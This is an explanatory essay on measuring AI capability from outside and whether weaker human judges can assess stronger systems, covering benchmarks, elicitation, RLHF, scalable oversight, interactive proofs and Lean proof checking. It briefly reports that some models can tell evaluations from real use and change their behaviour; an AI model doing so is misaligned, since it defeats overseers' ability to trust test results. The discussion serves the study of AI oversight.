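# Measuring AI capability from outside, and whether humans can judge systems smarter than themselves

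## What does it mean to measure an AI's capability from outside?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or, when connected to tools, actions on a computer. Engineers choose the training data and procedure but do not program each ability individually, so when training ends, even the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

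Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use test results to decide whether an AI system is safe to release, and that companies use them to decide which work to hand over to it. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) in several of its provisions. Testing is easier when the people who write and mark the tests know more about the subject than the system does. On a growing number of tasks they know less, which makes it unclear how much to rely on the results.

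### Capability and performance

A system's capability is what it can do under some achievable conditions, including conditions nobody has tried yet. Evaluators infer it from performance, which is what the system did in a given test. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, complain that most evaluators skip this inference and report the score as if it were the capability. They contrast general benchmarks with tests of a program that detects one rare disease. Everyone agrees that such a program should catch the disease when it is present without raising false alarms, and that determines which statistics to report. Accuracy would be a poor choice, because a program that never reports the disease is almost always right. A general benchmark gives no such guidance. A single question may draw on factual recall, command of language and several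 sorts of reasoning, and a higher score doesn't show which of them improved.

Most benchmarks in effect borrow the oldest model in human testing, classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and does not depend on ability, so with enough questions it washes out. Jo and Wilson argue that language models violate this assumption systematically. For question *i* they suggest something closer to

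φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s is the shift that comes from the wording of the question, r the shift from settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's output, and g the shift from context, such as instructions that precede the question. More questions shrink ε. They do nothing about a setting or an instruction that stays the same throughout the test, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much of it is θ.

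*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) draws a related distinction between performance-oriented evaluation, which records how well a system did on a particular test, and capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the underlying factors that explain the result. Burden prefers the latter, especially for safety, but concedes that it is harder because the evaluator has to understand how a task's difficulty and the system's ability together determine whether it succeeds.

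Elicitation is the effort to get a system to show its full capability. Methods include better prompts, tools, software that lets a model plan and retry, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one policy that lists most of these techniques and ties the effort to the resources a plausible attacker would have. The policy scored 75% on this point because the graders wanted more detail about those resources. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report model capabilities, cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes in model version on certain tasks that require a series of actions.

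A system has a capability if it does the task under at least one achievable set of conditions, so a single success proves the capability. A failure does not prove that the system lacks it, because evaluators try only a few of the achievable conditions and the system might succeed under others.

A success is evidence of capability only if it is genuine. A model that picks the right option out of four may have guessed, and one that reproduces an answer from its training data has shown only memory. A correct new proof of a hard theorem is unlikely to come from either. Chance also weakens the evidence from failures, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail fifty times in a row about 60% of the time.

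### What people put into the measurement

People make or choose every part of an evaluation: the tasks, the answer key, the grading and the standard the score is compared with. Carro and colleagues separate two roles that the literature often merges. An annotator labels the test data before the test, for instance by recording the right answer to each question, and an evaluator judges what the system produced. The distinction matters for strong systems because an annotator can take weeks or start from a known result, whereas an evaluator has to judge whatever the system produces. The annotator's answer is called ground truth when it is correct and known independently of both the evaluator and the system.

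*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Benchmark developers wrote at least some of the tasks by hand in 43.3% of them, reused material from older benchmarks in 42.6%, and drew on human exams or other existing sources in 38.2%. Exam questions reflect the conditions they were written for. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it would therefore not predict performance on larger numbers.

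The same review found that 81.3% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer, and only 13.0% used human ratings. Most of the human judgement in this period therefore went into the answer keys, and little went into reading what the models wrote. Language models already generated tasks for 31.2% of the benchmarks and acted as judge in 17.1%. For that work, the human contribution was the decision to trust the models.

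Only 32.4% of the benchmarks came with a human baseline, the measured performance or completion time of people on the same tasks. Baselines are expensive when the tasks are long. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise so that they could express a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Cotra (2026), writing as a METR employee in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the completion times for long tasks in METR's suite are more often guessed than measured. Human baselines are therefore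 least reliable on the long tasks needed to measure the strongest systems.

### Three senses of "outside"

People who evaluate AI systems can be outside them in three separate ways. They cannot see inside the system, they see only a small sample of its behavior, and, more and more often, they cannot do the task they are judging. A driving examiner has the first two limits, because she cannot see into a learner's head and watches only one short drive, but she does know how to drive. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

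Evaluators can see an AI's behaviour but little of the computation behind it. How much they can see depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access gives full access to the system: the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the values the model computes while producing an answer), the gradients (which show how a small change in those numbers would change the result), and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper adds a fourth, confusingly named category, "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code and the findings of internal tests. People can only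 partly interpret the enormous collection of numbers that white-box access provides, so even a developer testing its own model is measuring it from outside to some degree.

Evaluators may also lack the skill to do the task. The ability gap is how much better the system is at the task than its judge. Access to the model does not close this gap. An engineer who has all of a model's weights is no better able than someone without them to judge a proof by the model that neither can follow.

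Finally, evaluators see the test but not the conditions in which a model will later be used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evaluation gap. It cites medical research covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Test designers cannot foresee everything that users will try, and their tests do not always resemble ordinary use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. According to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can also tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

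Learner drivers behave better for the examiner too, but she can allow for that because she knows a lot about how people drive and go wrong. An evaluator's experience of human test-takers is a poor guide to what a model's good result implies about the next task, because models make systematic errors that people do not, as Jo and Wilson point out. For example, a model can fail when someone rephrases a question without changing its meaning.

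### Grading, ranking and bounding

People who say they are "evaluating" a model may be doing any of three jobs, and the jobs make very different demands.

Grading an answer means deciding whether it is correct, or good enough. The judge needs a standard for that answer but doesn't need to know anything else about the system. A judge far weaker than the system can grade the answer when there is ground truth or a mechanical check to use.

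Ranking means deciding which of two systems is better at something. In one respect this is easier than measuring absolute ability, because errors that affect both systems equally cancel out, and a judge can get the order right without knowing either system's absolute level. Chess ratings work this way, since anyone can see who won. But errors often affect the two systems unequally. If elicitation matters more than model version, as METR found on some tasks, an older model with good prompts and tools can outrank a newer one without them. Rankings can depend on the statistical theory used, too. Item response theory, a method from human testing, accounts for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates, and Jo and Wilson note that under it two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Many published rankings are also less reliable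 than they look, because only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bounding means stating the most that a system can do, or that it cannot do some particular thing. Decisions about safety often need a bound. A developer who wants to release a model on the ground that it could not help anyone build a weapon is making a claim about every achievable set of conditions. This is harder to support than a claim that the model can do something, which a success can establish. Perfect grading does not help much, because even a thousand correctly marked failures show only that the model failed under the conditions someone tried. People easily mistake a low score for a bound. *Frontier Lag* describes what the evaluator Apollo Research calls the "evals gap", in which models that fail without examples, tools or supporting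 software often succeed once the evaluator supplies better elicitation.

### A proof, a code base and a research plan

How hard these jobs are depends heavily on what the system produces. If it produces a mathematical proof in a formal language, for example, a small program can check the proof line by line. The judge still has to read the statement at the top to make sure it is the theorem she asked for, but she doesn't need to be able to find the proof herself, or even follow it.

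A large code base is harder to judge. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. The code may contain many subtle bugs, and people are not good at finding all the bugs even in code that other people wrote. Automatic tests help, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A judge can be confident that the program works as expected on a few hundred inputs and still have little idea what it does on the rest.

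Nobody can check the value of a research plan when it arrives. That value shows only after years of work, and even then nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have yielded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a similar, small-scale exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. This measure relied on expert opinion, which deserves weight because METR's staff design evaluations for a living, but it would deserve less if the models were better at the job than the staff.

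### Human judgement as a training signal

Besides measuring these systems, human judgement shapes them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts those numbers until 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) matches, as closely as possible, how often people prefer answer A to answer B. The developer then trains the language model, by trial and reward, to produce answers with a high r. This rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, which is much the same as rewarding good answers when people can recognise them. Otherwise, people's mistakes become part of the training target, and a later test with similar graders will tend to miss the problem because those graders make the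 same mistakes.

Leike expected RLHF to start failing at about that point. He argued that AI systems can attempt harder tasks as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He proposed scalable oversight, which uses AI assistance and other methods to let people supervise systems that may outperform them.

Developers can avoid human graders on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much recent progress has come on those tasks. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks with answers that are harder to verify may not have seen it. Some of the apparent lag on other tasks could be due to measurement, since improvement is harder to detect where nobody can grade the answers with confidence.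 But the failure of the AI-designed evaluations suggests that at least part of the lag is real.

The question of who can judge a model's work was fairly theoretical while models handled only tasks that a specialist could redo in an afternoon. In March 2026, Cotra reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Where no automatic check exists, a specialist would need four working days to verify the result of a single 32-hour task by redoing it.

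## Why might a less able judge fail to recognise greater ability?

A specialist can check a model's work by redoing it only if she is capable of doing it. When the model is better at the task than she is, it is tempting to conclude that she cannot judge its work at all. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. To grade an answer, a judge must know what makes it good.
2. A judge who is less able than the system does not know what makes the system's best answers good.
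3. Therefore, the judge cannot grade the system's best answers.

The conclusion follows only if "know what makes it good" means the same thing in both premises. The phrase could mean understanding why the answer is right, or having some reliable sign that it is right. Every judge needs a reliable sign, but a judge can be bad at a task and still have one. For example, someone who cannot do long division can mark a page of it with a calculator. Weaker judges often lack understanding, but this stops them from judging only where understanding is the one reliable sign available. The disagreement is about how often that happens.

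### Telling a physician from an impostor

In Plato's *Charmides*, written about 2,400 years ago, Socrates argues that only someone who knows medicine can tell a true physician from a pretender. He is examining the idea that wisdom is a "science of science", a knowledge of who knows what, with no subject of its own. Someone with only this wisdom might see that a physician has knowledge of some kind. To find out which kind, he would have to ask about health and disease, and he could not tell whether the answers were true. Socrates concludes that a person can recognise only a fellow practitioner of his own art.

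Socrates' examiner judges a candidate only by comparing what he says and does with what medicine teaches. He never checks whether the patients recover. Recovery is noisy evidence, since many patients get better untreated and some die under the best care, but a layperson who followed enough of them could learn something. Socrates makes a good case that general shrewdness can't replace subject knowledge for someone listening to an expert talk, but he doesn't show that a layperson has no other way to find a physician.

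He also compares someone who knows medicine with someone who knows none. People who evaluate AI systems are more often lesser experts judging a greater one, so it matters how quickly judgement worsens as skill declines.

### Students marking other students

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed that in subjects such as grammar, the skills needed to produce a correct answer are the same ones needed to recognise it, in one's own work or anyone else's. To test this, they gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter, gave each five tests that other students had completed, and asked how many questions each test-taker had got right.

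The top students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom students. Over the five tests, the top students' errors totalled 9.2 questions, while the bottom students' totalled 17.4, or about 3.5 per test. The bottom students could still tell better tests from worse ones to some extent. The study was small, and the difference in correlations was only just statistically significant. All the tests also came from one population of students, so the result gives little idea of how people would mark work far beyond their own ability.

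The students then looked at their own tests again. Those in the top quarter realised that the others had done worse than they had assumed, and raised their estimates of their own rank. Those in the bottom quarter did not lower their estimates, even though most of the work they had just seen was better than their own.

The paper is famous for a different result, about self-assessment, which critics have disputed for two decades. The bottom quarter of participants scored at the 10th percentile on average but placed their performance at the 61st. Some of this gap would appear even if everyone had equally poor insight. A very low score is partly bad luck, which people's guesses about themselves don't reflect, so the guesses fall closer to the average. People at the bottom of a scale also have little room to underestimate themselves. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation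 of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explain the pattern statistically rather than psychologically. *Skill and self-knowledge* reproduced the pattern while measuring skill on a separate set of trials, and found that differences in people's insight into their own performance contributed almost nothing to it. But Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the research with about 4,000 people in each of two studies, and their results favoured a model in which poor performers are less able to tell whether their answers are correct.

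The objection is much weaker against the marking experiment. Kruger and Dunning compared the marks each student gave other people with those people's actual scores, so bad luck on the marker's own test could not have produced the errors.

Kruger and Dunning also ran a training experiment that is hard to explain as an artefact. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, then gave half the students about ten minutes of instruction. Among students who had scored in the bottom quarter, those with the training correctly sorted an average of 9.3 of their ten answers into right and wrong. Those without it sorted only 3.5 correctly, fewer than the five expected from guessing. The untrained students had consistently applied a mistaken rule and used the same rule to check their work. The training worked by teaching students to solve the puzzles, so they were no longer less able judges. Nobody can give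 such training to people judging a system that is better than every available teacher.

These results come from subjects in which knowing the rules is most of the skill. Kruger and Dunning point out that a basketball coach may understand the game very well without being able to dunk, and that art appraisers can value calligraphy they could not produce. Likewise, if an AI system is better than its judge because it works faster or tries more options, the judge may still fully understand the result.

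### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) applies Socrates' problem to a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions of her own on the subject that she trusts enough to use. He lists five kinds of evidence she might still have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including their credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

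Arguments give a novice limited help in judging between two experts, because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which outsiders cannot check. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of expertise, but warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

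The value of agreement depends on how the experts reached their views. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds in favour of H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y repeats whatever X thinks, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of the truth. A thousand people who all defer to the same teacher therefore count as one opinion. Y's view is extra evidence only if Y had some chance of noticing a mistake by X.

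Evidence of bias is easier for outsiders to find. Goldman cites a review of cancer drug research in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. That difference is a reason to trust the pharmaceutical-sponsored studies less, though a novice cannot tell from it which individual studies are wrong.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has about who is an expert. A statement that only experts can judge when it is made can become something anyone can check later. In 2000, only people with astronomical expertise could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know how to repair her car can tell that it runs again. Repeated success is unlikely to be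 luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among medicines. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, those experts can vouch for others.

This does answer Socrates, but it mostly gives the novice a reason to trust the expert and little help in judging a particular answer. She believes today's prediction because the astronomer is usually right, so if it is a rare mistake, she will not notice until the predicted day arrives. Goldman concedes that records are also often missing. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic, and questions whether novices who try to settle such disputes reliably end up with better justified beliefs.

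### Predicting the win but not the move

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author would have to be as smart as the character to work out what the character would do. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built on this idea. The essay *Vingean uncertainty* explains it using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers could not predict them all, but they could predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed.

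The essay also imagines a spectator who assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about the next move for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

This is good news for ranking, since the spectator only has to let the two programs play each other and see which one wins.

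It helps much less with grading. Suppose both programs make the same bizarre move in the same position. The spectator should guess that Deep Blue saw something she missed and that RandomBlue blundered. The moves are identical, so the difference between her grades comes entirely from what she already believed about the players. That is a sensible way to bet, but an evaluator can't use such grades to find out how strong a player is, because she needed to know that to assign them. She would also give Deep Blue credit for its blunders.

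The essay rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. In its example, an engineer could recognise a huge alien machine with superconducting cables as the product of great intelligence without knowing what the machine was for. But she could do so because she knows what good engineering looks like, so she is hardly an outsider in Socrates' sense.

### The argument about AI

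In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim makes this argument about AI, using chess as an example. If researchers in 1970 had asked grandmasters to grade chess programs' moves, the method would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Researchers could still compare chess programs by having them play games, and Manheim accepts that people can also check much of mathematics. He worries about fields where there are no such contests and people can't check the answers.

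An AI system might detect cancers on scans where no human can see anything. If human readings of the scans serve as the answer key, those detections count as false alarms, and the system scores worse than doctors because it finds cancers they miss. Following up the patients may reveal the truth a year later, much as with Goldman's eclipse. Treatment advice is harder to check, because if the system recommends a better drug and doctors reject it as a mistake, no patient takes it and there is no outcome to observe. A clinical trial could show whether the drug is better without anyone understanding why it works, but someone must first think the recommendation promising enough to test. A system's track record can therefore leave out the advice that people are least able to appreciate.

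Pesce goes further in *Relative Superintelligence*, describing a "discernment horizon" beyond which people cannot measure any difference a smarter model makes, because "measurement requires comprehension". But spectators measured the improvement in chess programs without understanding the moves. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes that one cognitive system cannot fully evaluate another that works on fundamentally different principles. Yet people easily check pocket calculators, which work on very different principles from a brain. The proposal may still hold if "fully" is read strictly, but in that sense people do not fully evaluate their human colleagues either.

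Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives the idea a mathematical form. He describes a judge by the inputs she can tell apart. If two inputs look identical to her, she must give both the same verdict. He then proves that a system which draws every distinction the judge draws can discriminate finely enough to pass any test she can grade, as long as every question has an acceptable answer. A pass therefore puts a lower bound on how finely the system can discriminate, but no upper bound. Better elicitation of the system does not raise that lower bound, but a sharper judge does. A group of judges can be sharper than any one of them if they notice different things. A second judge who draws the same distinctions as the first adds nothing, which is close to Goldman's point about disciples.

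The theorem is about the ability to tell things apart, which Mahran says is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that simply outputs its input distinguishes every input and may be able to do nothing else. For the same reason, the limit on what a judge can tell apart does not limit how hard a task she can grade. Someone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a large number even if she could never have found them.

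Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, compares the evaluator to a student marking the teacher's solution, but she thinks practical methods exist. Evaluators can test whether the output does its job, use another AI as the judge, or compare systems with each other. Using an AI judge mostly shifts the problem to deciding whether to trust that judge. Testing the output directly works well when the goal is measurable, but Huyen admits that many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no measurable goal. *Measuring ASI* suggests asking the AI to write an exam that human experts cannot pass. This would be impressive only if people could verify the answers, because experts would also fail an exam full of nonsense.

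Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, question the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale, which phrases like "less able judge" imply. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within one field. If so, a judge who could not have written a proof may still catch an elementary error in it. The same unevenness makes track records less useful. A person who reliably solves hard problems in a field can usually solve the easier ones, but evaluators cannot assume this of an AI.

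### Which judgements are at risk

The argument is strongest against grading a single answer when the judge has no answer key, no later outcome and nothing else to go on. A simple model shows how bad this can be, and why ranking often survives. Suppose a judge marks yes/no questions by comparing each answer with her own. She is right with probability p, the system is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. She marks an answer correct when both of them are right or both are wrong, so the system's expected score is

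pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

If a judge is right 70% of the time, a perfect system scores 70%, because she marks it wrong whenever she is wrong herself. A system that is right 90% of the time scores 66%. She still ranks the two systems correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to four, so she needs many more questions to be confident in the ranking.

The ranking fails if the judge is wrong more often than she is right, as the untrained students were about their own logic answers, because better systems then get lower scores. It can also fail if the system's errors are not independent of the judge's. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a system that makes exactly the same mistakes as her scores 100% and beats a perfect system. RLHF can push a system towards sharing its judges' mistakes. Contests with clear rules avoid both problems because the result doesn't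 depend on a judge's opinion.

Bounding a system's ability is difficult even for a perfect judge, and a weak judge adds the risk of mistaking a success for a failure, as with the cancers counted as false alarms. This error makes systems look less capable than they are, which is dangerous when a developer wants to show that a model cannot do something harmful. How much the error matters depends on the ability being judged. A judge can see that hacking software has opened a locked computer without understanding the software, but a reviewer who knows less chemistry than the model could mistake a workable new weapon design for nonsense.

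## When can a weaker judge check a stronger system's work?

A judge can grade an answer she could never have produced if it comes with something she can check. Computer scientists have studied this situation for decades, usually with a powerful but untrusted machine as the stronger party.

### Checking and finding

Suppose someone wants to factorise 8,051. If she tries each prime number in turn, she will fail 22 times before she reaches 83. If a machine gives her the factors 83 and 97, she can check them with one multiplication. The search gets much harder as the numbers grow, but the check is still one multiplication.

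Another example is 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. It asks whether some setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. With switches a, b, c and d, the list might be:

- a is on, or b is on, or c is off
- a is off, or c is on, or d is on
- b is off, or c is off, or d is on
- a is off, or b is off, or d is off

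Switching on a and d and leaving b and c off works, as anyone can confirm by reading down the list. Four switches have only 16 possible settings and a hundred have about 10³⁰, but checking a proposed setting still takes one pass through the list.

Computer scientists use NP for the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly, and P for those that a computer can solve quickly. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, so it remains a conjecture that checking is easier than finding in general. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote in a 1956 letter, described in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their thinking about yes/no questions to it.

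In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved that finding a solution is somewhat easier than most experts had assumed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that for some c > 0, every method for solving 3-SAT with n switches needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method needs about 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, which eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions, more than any computer could store. In practice, checking a setting is still far easier than finding one that works.

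Checking is only easy, however, when the machine finds a working setting and can show it to the judge. If the machine reports that no setting works, there is no similarly short evidence to check, so the judge cannot tell whether the problem has no solution or the machine searched badly.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

Interactive proofs deal with some of these cases by letting the judge ask questions. The classic example, from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in the 1980s, concerns graphs, which are dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at each dot, but they are not isomorphic. The difference is obvious in a small drawing but can be very hard to see in a list of a million connections.

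If two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can show the relabelling. If the prover says they are not, the checker can test that claim as follows:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover must say which graph she started with.

If the graphs are different, an all-powerful prover always gets this right. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess the coin flip and is right half the time. Its chance of guessing right in all of 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

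The checker never works out how the graphs differ. Someone who can't taste any difference between two wines can test a friend's palate in the same way, by pouring the wines in a random order out of the friend's sight. The friend's failure would be less informative, since the wines may differ even if the friend can't tell them apart.

The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir completed in 1990, shows how far this approach can go. IP is the class of problems whose answers a fast checker can verify by questioning an untrusted, all-powerful prover. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes proving that no setting of the switches works, and many questions about who wins a board game with perfect play. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that it also includes the problems quantum computers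 can solve efficiently.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when at least one of x and y is on and 0 when both are off, so its sum over the four settings is the number of settings that work, which is 3. If a lying prover says 4, the checker asks for a formula in x that gives the sum over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, and its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to send a different straight line, such as the constant 2. The checker then picks a random whole number for x from one to a million, say 5. The prover's formula gives 2, but when the checker puts x = 5 into the original expression and adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1, she gets 6. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the million choices would have hidden the lie.

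With more switches, the checker replaces them with random numbers one at a time and evaluates the full expression only once, at the end. A prover can use the same method to show that the count is zero, the claim that had no short proof before.

These results apply only under strict conditions. The claim must be exact enough to turn into a graph or a formula, and "this is the better treatment" is not. The checker needs fresh random choices that the prover cannot predict. If the prover could see the coin flips in the graph test, it would pass every round even if its claim were false. The checker must also take part in many rounds herself, because a record of somebody else's session could be faked. An honest AI system is not all-powerful, so it may be unable to answer follow-up questions even when its original answer is correct. Debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other, is a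 form of interactive proof with competing provers.

### Conversation with a language model as a proof

In the classical theory the checker is an algorithm that never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a fallible person in that role. A language model defends a fixed claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. One failed check leads to rejection. Each passed check multiplies a running measure of evidence by 1/q̄, where

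q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person does it correctly, and c is the lowest chance that she does it correctly. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ. The paper proves that with this rule she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model answers. Questions that only clarify the argument don't count as evidence.

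The running example is a conference schedule that the model has labelled conflict-free. An organiser lists everything that must hold, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once, and checks items at random, allowing repeats. Suppose one of 50 items fails, and she wants at most a 5% chance of accepting the schedule. Each check has a 98% chance of missing the conflict, so she needs 149 checks that all pass, about three times as many as checking every item once. If she does each check correctly only 99% of the time, she needs 150, and if every mistake leads her to reject the schedule, she will accept a perfect one only 22% of the time.

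Random checks are much more useful when a false claim would fail many of them. For example, a person can check the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. Each check exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five are enough for the same 5% target, and the careful but fallible organiser would accept a correct product about 95% of the time. In a similar example, Zhang and colleagues find that five such checks meet their targets while direct multiplication with the same effort does not, though they assumed the figures for mental effort rather than measuring them.

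The arithmetic in the proof of IP = PSPACE likewise rewrites a claim so that a lie in one place shows up almost everywhere the checker might look. Nobody knows how to do this for a legal argument or a medical recommendation, where one bad premise can sit among 50 good ones. The guarantee also depends on q, and nobody knows its value for a typical follow-up question.

In the paper's experiments, a second language model checked answers to two sets of very hard exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not all, the answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. The checker rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers told the prover to defend. No people took part, so the experiments leave c unknown as well.

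### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can do all the checking. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, and a program called a proof assistant checks each one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users share a library, mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. Formal proofs used to take a lot of human work, about 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. In 2026 an Anthropic system wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

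A small program called the kernel performs Lean's final check and is a good example of a weak judge of strong work. OpenAI and Anthropic both published Lean proofs with their refutations of ETH on October 26, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's model had found its method ten days earlier without human input.

On November 23, the two companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two still differ only in their signs. The determinant is quick to compute, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent cannot be computed quickly using only addition and multiplication (Naru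 News, 2026, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*). Anthropic's proof takes 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file. People still have to check that this theorem is the one they meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement fails when all three are 0.

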